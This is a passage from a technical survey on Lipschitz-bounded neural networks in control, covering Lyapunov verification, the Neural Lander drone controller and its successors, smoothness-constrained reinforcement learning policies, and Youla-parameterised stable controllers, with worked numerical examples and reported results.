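If V(x) = ‖G(x) − G(0)‖², then V lies between a²‖x‖² and b²‖x‖². The lower bound makes V positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. An upper Lipschitz bound alone doesn't guarantee this, since the zero function also satisfies it.

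This removes the faster of the two checks. For the pole on a cart, Wei and colleagues needed 0.35 seconds to verify that V is positive and 13 seconds to verify that it decreases. Pauli and Barreau train the controller so that V decreases, but the decrease must still be verified afterwards. Near the equilibrium, they avoid the grid's problem by adding a nonlinear correction to a stabilising linear controller. The correction shrinks with the square of the distance to the equilibrium, so the linear part dominates nearby and guarantees stability there. Their theorem on global stability requires a condition to hold at every state outside that neighbourhood, but a finite grid can establish this only on a bounded region.

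### Sampling without a Lipschitz bound

In *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers on Matrix Lie Groups*, Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026) analyse controllers already trained by reinforcement learning to steer an object to a given orientation or position. Their Lyapunov function is the sum of squared distances to the goal over the whole future trajectory. Without discounting, it falls at each step by the current squared distance, so a network can learn it from single steps.

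Near the goal, this decrease approaches zero but the network's fitting error does not. The method therefore replaces the network's output there with the exact quadratic term for the linearised loop, blending the two gradually.

One of the five terms in the training loss penalises the spectral norms of the network's weights. This encourages a smooth function, but Tariq and colleagues do not derive a Lipschitz bound from it, so they can't extend their checks from sampled states to the states in between. They give a formal proof only for rotations in a plane, which have one dimension. This proof uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single values. For rotations in space and for combined rotation and movement, which have three to six dimensions, they rely on random samples and a search for counterexamples.

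On 93 of 94 closed loops, a million new random points included none inside the estimated region that violated a condition. This is good evidence that violations are rare, but the test can miss a wider region of them than one might expect. In six dimensions, a cube with sides 12% as long as those of the whole region has three millionths of its volume, so a million random points would miss it about 5% of the time.

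A violation of the Lyapunov conditions does not prove that the loop is unstable. Tariq and colleagues simulated actuators that act along axes rotated by 5 to 40 degrees. In 21 of 32 cases, including all 16 with rotations of 30 or 40 degrees, the region computed for the unrotated axes no longer met the conditions, yet every simulated trajectory that started in it still reached the goal. They kept the controllers and computed new Lyapunov functions or new levels for the changed loops.

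## Neural Lander: a drone controller with a Lipschitz-bounded network

In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) used a conventional controller to fly the drone and a network to predict only the force that the controller's model leaves out. Giving the network this narrower task let them avoid the search over states that Wei and colleagues' verifier needs. Their stability proof requires two facts about the network, a Lipschitz bound and a limit on its prediction error, however many neurons the network has.

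### The missing force

Near the ground, the air that a drone's rotors push down increases their lift. This ground effect can leave a drone hovering just above the floor when it should land. The standard formula for the effect assumes steady airflow, but the flow under a landing drone is unsteady. Controllers that correct for accumulated error respond slowly.

To calculate the missing force from flight data, Shi and colleagues multiplied the drone's mass by its acceleration, then subtracted gravity and the thrust that a bench test predicts for the given rotor speeds. They trained a ReLU network to predict this force from the drone's height, velocity, orientation and motor commands. The network runs inside a control loop, but it is trained by supervised learning on recorded examples, not by reinforcement learning, and its weights stay fixed during flight.

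The network has four hidden layers and therefore five weight matrices. Spectral normalisation rescales each matrix to a norm of γ^(1/5), so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most γ. All layers are fully connected, which avoids the problem with reshaped convolution kernels in GAN discriminators.

In flight, the controller works out the force F₀ that would bring the drone back to its path if there were no ground effect. It then asks the rotors for

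F₀ − f(x, u),

where f is the network's prediction, x the drone's state and u the motor command (the squared speeds of the four rotors).

### Finding the motor command

The prediction depends on the command u, but the controller needs the prediction to compute u. Shi and colleagues solve this by repeated substitution. They insert the previous command into the network, compute a new command from the prediction, and use that one at the next step. Let B be the matrix that converts motor commands into thrust and torques, and L the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to u, which is at most γ. With the state held fixed, the substitution is a contraction if

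‖B⁻¹‖ · L < 1,

where ‖B⁻¹‖ is the spectral norm of the inverse of B. The commands then converge to the only solution.

In an example with invented numbers, each unit of a drone's single command u adds 2 newtons of thrust. The required upward force is 15 newtons, and the network predicts a ground effect of 1 + 0.4u newtons. Each new command is calculated from the previous one as (15 − 1 − 0.4u)/2, or 7 − 0.2u. Starting from 5, the commands are 6, 5.8, 5.84 and 5.832, approaching the solution of about 5.833. The product in the condition is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the error shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. If the predicted force were 1 + 3u, the product would be 1.5. A solution would still exist, at 2.8, but starting from 3 would give 2.5, 3.25 and 2.125, moving further from the solution each time.

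For a real quadrotor, the condition is much stricter than necessary. ‖B⁻¹‖ depends on the output the motors affect least, typically the torque that turns the drone about its vertical axis. But Shi and colleagues' proof holds the torques fixed, so the prediction changes only the thrust. Given the form of B, L would only need to be less than twice the thrust constant of one rotor.

### How close the drone stays to its path

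The real controller makes only one substitution per time step, so its prediction always uses a slightly outdated command. This is the second place where the proof needs the Lipschitz bound. Let s be the velocity error plus c times the position error, where c is a positive constant. The proof assumes that the command changes by at most ρ‖s‖ in one step, so the outdated command changes the prediction by at most Lρ‖s‖. If the network's prediction error is at most ε and the feedback gain is k, the Lyapunov function V = ½m‖s‖² satisfies

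dV/dt ≤ −(k − Lρ)‖s‖² + ε‖s‖,

where m is the drone's mass. (With gain matrices, c and k are their smallest eigenvalues.) The condition for stability is therefore

k > Lρ.

The feedback has to outweigh the effect of the outdated command. V then decreases whenever ‖s‖ exceeds ε/(k − Lρ), and the position error shrinks exponentially until it is at most

ε / (c · (k − Lρ)).

With invented values of ε = 0.5 newtons, k = 6, Lρ = 1 and c = 2, the drone ends up within 5 centimetres of its path. If Lρ were 5, the limit would be 25 centimetres.

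The Lipschitz bound limits how much the network can disturb a controller that is already stable, but it doesn't make the drone accurate. For example, a network that always predicts the same force has L = 0 and meets both conditions, yet its prediction error can be large.

### Assumptions

Besides a bounded target path, the theorem assumes the limit on changes in the command and the limit on the prediction error.

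The first of these cannot hold exactly. If s is zero, the command cannot change, but even a drone exactly on course needs a different thrust as it descends into the ground effect. Shi and colleagues' informal justification instead supports a small constant limit on the change. With a constant limit, the condition k > Lρ is no longer necessary, and a larger L increases the final error.

The limit ε on the prediction error has to hold for every state and command in the region where the drone operates, including those absent from the training data. If the true force is bounded, some finite limit exists on any bounded region, but the guarantee is useful only if the limit is small. Spectral normalisation limits how fast the network's prediction can change as its inputs change, but no proven limit is known for how fast the true force can change. Suppose the error is 0.2 newtons at a recorded height,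 the prediction changes by at most 1 newton per metre and the true force by at most 3. Half a metre away, the error can reach 0.2 + (1 + 3) × 0.5 = 2.2 newtons. Shi and colleagues support their assumption that the error stays within ε with the general observation that neural networks predict well on data similar to their training data.

Neural Lander calls its controller globally stable, but the proof applies only while the drone stays in the region where the bound ε holds. The paper also doesn't report γ or the thrust constant, so readers can't check the first condition for the drone used in the flight tests.

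### Flight tests

An expert pilot flew a 1.47-kilogram quadrotor for 350 seconds to collect the training data. The first 250 seconds covered heights from 5 centimetres to 1.5 metres, and the rest was random movement. The baseline was the same controller without the network.

In take-off and landing tests, the baseline controller stopped the drone about 13 centimetres too high, while Neural Lander brought it to the ground. Neural Lander also reduced sideways drift by up to 90%. A linear model in place of the network had a smaller height error than the baseline but still did not land the drone, so the extra layers were useful.

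The second task was to follow an ellipse that passed over a table, where the ground effect changes abruptly at the edge. Shi and colleagues collected new data for this and added the horizontal position to the network's inputs. The height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres. The network predicted the measured forces better than the standard ground-effect formula did, but they did not fly a controller that uses the formula, so the tests don't show how much better the network is in flight.

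Without spectral normalisation, the network could produce unexpected outputs that led to a crash. This is the most direct evidence that the constraint matters in practice, but Shi and colleagues don't say how often it happened, or whether the cause was a diverging command or a bad prediction in unfamiliar conditions. Plots of the predictions with and without normalisation suggest that a bad prediction is at least possible. The normalised network was much smoother, including at descent speeds of 1 to 2 metres per second, which the training data did not cover. The paper has no measured forces at those speeds to compare with the predictions.

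### Swarms and wind

Later controllers from the same group kept spectral normalisation, but its role in the proofs changed. *Neural-Swarm* (Shi, Hönig and colleagues, 2020) predicts the downward push on a drone that flies beneath others. Its network receives only the relative positions and velocities of the neighbours, not the motor command, so the controller can compute the command directly and no longer needs the contraction condition. The stability theorem doesn't include the Lipschitz constant either, and instead assumes a limit on how quickly the prediction error changes. The group still found normalisation particularly important on these small drones because their sensors are noisy.

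When two drones swapped places, the largest height error fell from 9.4 to 2.4 centimetres. But with four drones, a network trained only on two-drone flights raised the error from 20.9 to 29.4 centimetres, so a Lipschitz bound does not make up for missing data. In *Neural-Swarm2* (2020), Shi, Hönig and colleagues extended the method to 16 drones of two sizes and treated the ground as another kind of neighbour. The drones flew with as little as 24 centimetres of vertical distance between them, while earlier work had required 60.

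In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) returned to a network that takes the motor command as an input. The network outputs four functions that are useful in any wind, and the controller predicts the force as a weighted sum of these functions, updating the weights during flight. They trained the network on 12 minutes of flight in winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. In winds of 12.1 metres per second, the mean tracking error was 8.7 centimetres, compared with 21.6 for a conventional nonlinear controller and 11.2 for the same adaptation method without the learned functions.

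O'Connell and colleagues cite Neural Lander for the claim that the command converges, but the Lipschitz constant of a weighted sum grows with the weights, which change in flight. Normalising the network is therefore enough for convergence only if the sum's weights also stay below some limit. In *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees*, He, Choudhary and Shi (2024) go further and update every layer during flight. They report 19–39% better tracking in wind than several other adaptive controllers.

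### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Lipschitz constraint and adds an observer, an algorithm that estimates unknown forces from the difference between the drone's expected and measured motion. The network makes an immediate prediction, and the observer corrects the network's errors. The observer can track the remaining error only if that error changes slowly. A steep network makes it change faster, especially when the drone is off course. The stability proof is therefore a small-gain argument, which requires the Lipschitz constant to be small enough relative to how strongly the controller and the observer damp their own errors.

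They compared the method with a basic feedback controller alone, with a Neural Lander-style network added, and with only the observer added. All networks had learned from landings on flat ground. The mean height errors, in centimetres, were:

| Flight | Feedback only | With network | With observer | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing on flat ground | 10.95 | 2.49 | 1.84 | 0.37 |
| Landing beside a slope | – | 3.74 | 0.66 | 1.53 |
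| Fast flight near the ground | 4.08 | 5.47 | 1.91 | 4.09 |

In fast flight, using the network alone was worse than using no network, even though it had a Lipschitz bound. This shows the weakness in Neural Lander's assumption about ε. The proof can still hold, but with a much larger error. Even with the observer correcting it, the network made performance worse until Zhang and colleagues retrained it on 30 seconds of the new kind of flight, which reduced the error to 0.89 centimetres.

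They also varied the Lipschitz bound of the network in the combined controller:

| Lipschitz bound | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on flat ground (cm) | 2.73 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 1.43 |
| Error beside a slope (cm) | 1.69 | 0.63 | 1.53 | 2.59 |

A tight bound prevents the network from fitting the ground effect, while a loose one makes it sensitive to noise and unreliable in new conditions. The best bound was lower beside the slope than on flat ground, which fits this explanation. But the five largest errors all had standard deviations of at least 2 centimetres, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The bounds also apply to rescaled inputs and outputs, so their values don't carry over to another drone.

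*Learning on the Fly* (2025) replaces the constraint with a penalty on spectral norms in the training loss, which does not guarantee any chosen bound. The stated reason for the penalty is better prediction outside the training data.

Hsieh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight*, don't describe any Lipschitz limit. As in Neural-Swarm, their network receives only positions and velocities, so the controller can solve for the thrust directly. But without rotor speeds as input, the network can't represent how a force varies with rotor speed, which Neural Lander's network learned. They compensate with a simple physical model of the airflow beneath a drone, and the network learns only what this model misses. In flights with one drone below another, the physical model reduced the tracking error by 24%, and the network,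 trained on 28 seconds of data, reduced the remaining error by 29%.

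## Lipschitz-bounded policies in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike in Neural Lander, the network is usually the controller itself, so sudden changes in its output go straight to the motors. Trained policies often produce very different consecutive actions even though the state has hardly changed. Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, call this action fluctuation and attribute it to the high Lipschitz constants of policy networks. It wears out mechanical parts and can be dangerous. Training often does not discourage steep policies. In a simulator whose motors respond instantly, flipping between full left and full right does not reduce the reward unless the designer adds a penalty for it.

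### Observation errors in the loop

If a policy has a Lipschitz bound L, an error v in the observation changes the action by at most L‖v‖. Suppose a motor's torque ranges from −1 to 1 and the sensor error is at most 0.01. With L = 200, the error alone could switch the motor from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other, while with L = 4 it changes the torque by at most 0.04.

This limit covers a single action. How far the errors push the state over time also depends on the plant. Take the unstable plant from the small-gain section, whose next state is 1.1x + 0.2u, and the policy u = −k(x + v), where v is at most ε in size. Each step multiplies the state by 1.1 − 0.2k and adds up to 0.2kε, so in the long run the errors can hold the state as far from zero as

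0.2kε / (1 − |1.1 − 0.2k|).

This is 2ε for k = 1, about 1.1ε for k = 5 and 20ε for k = 10. The policy with k = 1 reacts least to each error, but it corrects the state so slowly that the errors add up. With k = 0, no error reaches the motor, but the state still diverges.

### Penalties on jerky actions

The simplest way to get a smoother policy is to add a penalty to the training loss. CAPS, for example, penalises differences between the policy's actions in successive states and in similar states. According to *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), such penalties add computation during training but none when the policy runs, because the network stays the same. They act only at the states that training visits, so they don't guarantee a Lipschitz bound.

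The weight of the penalty is also hard to choose. *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (2024) warns that the policy may do very little if the weight is too large and may keep oscillating if it is too small. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) penalises changes in the slope of the actions instead. The action sequences 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 0, 1 both change by 1 at every step, but this penalty affects only the second, which keeps reversing.

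### Layers with a built-in bound

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, built the bound into the policy network. They compared spectral normalisation and the orthogonal Cayley layer with two other types:

- AOL divides each column of a matrix A by the square root of the sum of absolute entries in the matching row of AᵀA. (The paper's formula leaves out the division, without which the layer would not be 1-Lipschitz.)
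- The Sandwich layer computes √2 · AᵀΨσ(√2 · Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), where σ is the activation, Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Spectral normalisation, AOL and the Cayley layer all limit each weight matrix to a norm of at most one. AOL turns the earlier matrix diag(10, 0.1) into the identity, whereas spectral normalisation shrinks its second entry to 0.01. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) introduced the Sandwich layer, which limits only the combined effect of the weights and the activation, using the same constraints on neurons as LipSDP. With ReLU, A = (1, 1)ᵀ/√2, B = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2 and Ψ = I, the layer outputs |x|, rather than the |x|/2 of a ReLU network with weight vectors of length one.

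To see why the Sandwich layer is 1-Lipschitz, let S be the diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes, which lie between 0 and 1. The layer's Jacobian is 2AᵀSB, because Ψ cancels. For any unit vectors p and q, let a = Ap and c = Bq. Then

2 Σ sᵢaᵢcᵢ ≤ ½ Σ (aᵢ + cᵢ)² ≤ 1.

The first step uses 4aᵢcᵢ ≤ (aᵢ + cᵢ)². The second step holds because the combined matrix [A B] has orthonormal rows, so multiplying by this matrix cannot lengthen the vector made of p and q, whose squared length is 2. Scaling the input and output each by √γ, as Wei and colleagues do for V, then gives the policy a Lipschitz bound of γ.

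### A task that needs abrupt switching

In the first experiment, the policy had to swing up and balance a pendulum using a torque of at most 1 newton-metre. The optimal policy switches sharply between full torque in one direction and the other. A pendulum hanging straight down, for instance, can swing up equally well on either side. A continuous policy that treats left and right alike would have to apply zero torque there and leave it hanging.

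How much a bound reduces reward depends on how often the state is near such a switch. Suppose the best action is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, and the reward is the action times the sign of x. With Lipschitz constant at most L, the best policy rises linearly from −1 to 1 as x goes from −1/L to 1/L. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average reward is 1 − 1/(2L) for any L of at least 1, which gives 0.995 for L = 100, 0.875 for L = 4 and 0.5 for L = 1.

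On the pendulum, a Sandwich policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 scored −157 and an unconstrained network scored −153, where zero would be perfect. A bound of 3 clearly harmed performance, which Barbara and colleagues expected because the optimal policy is not smooth. All the policies with looser bounds earned about the same reward as the unconstrained network, even though the researchers had tuned the training settings for that network.

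The unconstrained policy could not keep the pendulum upright when its observations were delayed by 0.1 seconds or perturbed by an attack of size 0.11. The policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 kept it upright in both cases, with only minor oscillations under attack. Because of its bound, such an attack can change the torque by at most 0.44 newton-metres at any moment. The evidence that the pendulum stays upright despite these changes is experimental, but the pattern was consistent across ten trained networks per setting, and robustness declined smoothly as the bound increased.

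### Pong

In the video game Pong, the policy sees greyscale images and chooses how to move its paddle. The bound applies to the scores of the possible moves, as in a classifier, so the chosen move can still jump. Barbara and colleagues did not compute certified radii from the margins. They added random noise, or used an optimiser to find perturbations that change the scores as much as possible, and recorded the average size at which the policy began to lose. The reward is the policy's goals minus its opponent's, at most 21. The table gives a selection of the results:

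| Policy | Lipschitz bound | Lower estimate of constant | Reward without attack | Noise needed to beat it | ℓ2 attack needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | – | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 60 | 24.7 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 9.8 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| AOL | 100 | 17.4 | 8.9 | 23.6 | 42.3 |
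| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 |
| Cayley | 20 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 23.1 | 129 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 12.4 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 99.2 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 |

A Sandwich policy with a bound of 10 did about half a goal worse than the unconstrained policy but withstood ℓ2 attacks more than ten times as large. Tightening the bound to 5 made the results slightly worse in every column, though Barbara and colleagues suspect that these policies had not finished training. Policies with looser bounds generally learned to win sooner.

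A small Lipschitz constant did not guarantee robustness. The spectrally normalised policy with a bound of 60 had an estimated constant about a thirtieth of the unconstrained policy's, yet it was easier to beat with noise and attacks. It barely won even when undisturbed, so a small disturbance was enough to make it lose. The type of layer also mattered. At a bound of 100, the Sandwich and spectrally normalised policies had almost the same estimated constant, but the Sandwich policy scored more than five goals higher and withstood ℓ2 attacks twice as large.

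The policy whose estimated Lipschitz constant came closest to its bound did not always perform best. At a bound of 10, the Cayley policy's estimated constant was 90% of the bound and the Sandwich policy's was 69%, but the Sandwich policy did better, which Barbara and colleagues attribute to its greater flexibility. The attack sizes are only upper limits on what the policies can withstand, because the attacks aimed to change the scores rather than to make the policy lose the game, and a better attack might succeed at a smaller size.

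### Letting the constant vary with the state

A single bound for all states has to be loose enough for the place where the task demands the sharpest switch. LipsNet can set a different limit in each state. It takes an ordinary network f with Jacobian J(x) and outputs

K(x) · f(x) / (‖J(x)‖ + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. K is either one trained number or the output of a second network that sees the state. A penalty on large values of K keeps the policy flat except where steepness earns enough reward.

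LipsNet divides a network's output by its local slope, which does not by itself prove a bound. Suppose f(x) is x up to 1 and 3x − 2 beyond it. Dividing each piece by its slope gives x and x − ⅔, both with slope one, but the output now drops from 1 to ⅓ at x = 1. With a smooth activation, the drop becomes a steep section. Variation in K across inputs also adds to the slope. LipsNet is therefore better evidence for smoother control than for a certified limit on the effect of an observation error.

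Song and colleagues report that LipsNet produced significantly smoother actions than an ordinary network and was more robust to noise, without losing control performance. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* applies the same normalisation to walking robots and uses a second network to adjust the local Lipschitz constant, balancing performance against robustness.

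A low Lipschitz constant dampens the response to real changes as much as the response to noise. *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats noisy observations and steep policies as separate causes of fluctuation. Its filter layer splits the observations into frequencies and learns during training which ones to keep. For example, if noise alternates between +0.05 and −0.05, a policy with constant 4 can change its action by 0.4 at every step. Averaging the last two observations removes this noise completely, but the average lags half a step behind a steadily changing signal.

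The second part of LipsNet++ is a controller network trained with a penalty on its Jacobian. Like the gradient penalty in WGAN-GP, this lowers the slope at sampled points but does not guarantee a bound elsewhere. Song and colleagues also tested the policy on a real miniature vehicle and reported better smoothness and noise robustness than earlier methods. Neither LipsNet nor LipsNet++ guarantees that the closed loop is stable.

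### The Youla construction

A different design, based on work by Youla and others in the 1970s on linear controllers, makes the loop stable for every choice of the network's parameters. It needs a controller that already stabilises the plant and a model that predicts the plant's behaviour. The learned network takes only the prediction error as input, and its output is added to the existing controller's action.

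With the inner controller from the small-gain section, the unstable scalar plant has the next state 0.5x + 0.2v, and a learned part v that depends directly on x needs a Lipschitz constant below 2.5. Suppose the controller instead runs a model whose state x̂ becomes 0.5x̂ + 0.2v, and the network sees only the error e = x − x̂. Subtracting the two equations gives

next e = 0.5e + w,

where w is the disturbance. The learned action v has cancelled, so the network cannot influence its own input. There is no new feedback loop to destabilise, and any stable network is safe, however large its constant.

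A stable policy can still perform badly. If the plant starts at 0.1, the model at 0, and v = 1,000e, the first action pushes the state to about 20 before it eventually returns to zero. Training still has to find parameters that perform well, but poor parameters can't make the state diverge.

The cancellation requires an exact model. If the true plant multiplies the state by 0.6 instead of 0.5, the learned action affects the prediction error with a gain of 0.1, so the small-gain theorem allows the network a Lipschitz constant of up to 10. Even with this model error, the network can have a larger constant than one that reacts directly to x, which would be limited to 2 because the plant's own gain is 0.5.

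### Youla-REN on a cart and pole

In *Youla-REN*, Wang and Manchester (2021) combined this construction with recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs). A REN has internal memory and is parameterized so that any parameter values give a network that is contracting and has a chosen Lipschitz bound γ. Contracting means that two runs with the same inputs but different starting states converge exponentially, and γ limits the change in the whole output signal relative to the change in the whole input signal. Because both properties hold for all parameter values, ordinary gradient descent can train a REN without the semidefinite programs of Junnarkar and colleagues. For a linear plant with uncertain parameters, the closed loop is contracting if γ < 1/α, where α bounds the gain from the learned action to the prediction error over all permitted plant parameters.

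The test used a linear model of a pole balanced on a cart, where the pole could weigh from 0.2 to 2 times as much as the cart. The condition allowed a γ of 60, while a network that reacted directly to the state was limited to a γ of about 6 and performed worse.

After 250 rounds of training, Youla-REN's cost was 0.55% above that of an optimal controller given the pole's weight. In the same arrangement, an LSTM's cost was 7.72% above the optimum, and that of a recurrent network with tanh neurons was 9.31% above. When the cart started from positions outside the training range, their gaps grew to between 12% and 17%, while Youla-REN stayed near the optimum. A recurrent ReLU network with no bound became unstable during training. These results support using the bound, but they come from only one simulated linear plant.

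Another test used a cost function that counted only control effort. Doing nothing and letting the pole fall minimises this cost, but the search included only stabilising policies, so it found one that kept the pole up with little effort. The state could still settle away from the target, because contraction makes all trajectories approach one another but doesn't determine where they end up.

### Nonlinear plants

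In 2023, Barbara, Wang and Manchester extended the method to nonlinear plants whose state the controller can observe only in part, assuming no disturbances. *React to Surprises* adds disturbances and sets out the conditions:

- The plant with its original controller is contracting and responds to inputs with a finite Lipschitz constant. The plant alone may be unstable.
- The observer, a model that estimates the hidden state from measurements, has the same two properties.
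- If the observer starts at the true state and nothing disturbs the plant, it reproduces the plant exactly.
- The functions involved are sufficiently smooth, though they can have kinks.

These conditions are no longer enough to keep the whole loop contracting. In the paper's counterexample, the next state is 0.5|x| + u + w, the observer copies this equation without w, and the network outputs u = min(2.5 − 5e, 0), where e is the prediction error. With a constant disturbance of w = 2, the state settles at about −1.4 from one starting point and keeps cycling between about −9 and 6 from another. The prediction error now contains 0.5|x| − 0.5|x̂|, which depends on the values of the state x and the observer's estimate x̂, not only on their difference. The learned action changes both values, so it again affects the error that the network takes as input.

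The state still stays bounded. The error obeys |next e| ≤ 0.5|e| + |w|, so with w = 2 it eventually stays within about 4, whatever the network outputs. *React to Surprises* proves in general that the state stays in a tube around the undisturbed trajectory, with a radius proportional to the size of the disturbance.

The closed loop is again fully contracting if the network's Lipschitz bound also meets a small-gain condition. It is also fully contracting without that condition if the controller measures the whole state and has an exact model. The controller can then predict each state from the previous measurement, so the prediction error equals the latest disturbance. In this case, every contracting and Lipschitz closed loop has a Youla form, and the restriction excludes none of them.

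### Updates while the controller is running

The Youla guarantee holds for each fixed set of parameters. Training can change the parameters between runs, but changing them during a run switches controllers, which can destabilise the loop. Saccani and colleagues limit the new controller's gain m according to the size of the state x at the switch, requiring g(m + 1)|x| ≤ r. They give two procedures based on this condition. The first attempts an update at fixed times and restricts the search to gains of at most r/(g|x|) − 1. The second fixes the gain in advance and waits to update until the state is small enough to meet the condition.

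They suggest choosing the budgets r by simulating the original controller and making each budget proportional to the size of the state at that time. This permits large updates early on and only small ones near the target. After the simulated period, the budgets shrink geometrically, which is fast enough for the stability proof.

Besides the two robots in a narrow gap, they simulated a robot that follows a circular path while avoiding two moving obstacles. At every time step, the controller attempted to update its parameters with 100 rounds of gradient descent, starting from their previous values. Over 50 runs, it had a lower and less variable cost than a controller trained in advance. It also outperformed a planner that computed a new sequence of actions at every step without accounting for how later actions could respond to disturbances.

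The guarantee used in this test assumes a disturbance of finite total size. The disturbance acted in all 300 steps, so the proof applies only if we assume that the disturbance stops afterwards. Another version of the theorem covers disturbances that never stop, but it guarantees that the state stays bounded rather than that it returns to zero.

These updates optimise a known cost using a model of the plant and sampled disturbances, whereas much of reinforcement learning has only observed rewards to work with. As future work, Saccani and colleagues propose enforcing their gain condition during reinforcement learning, so that the loop would remain stable while the policy improves.
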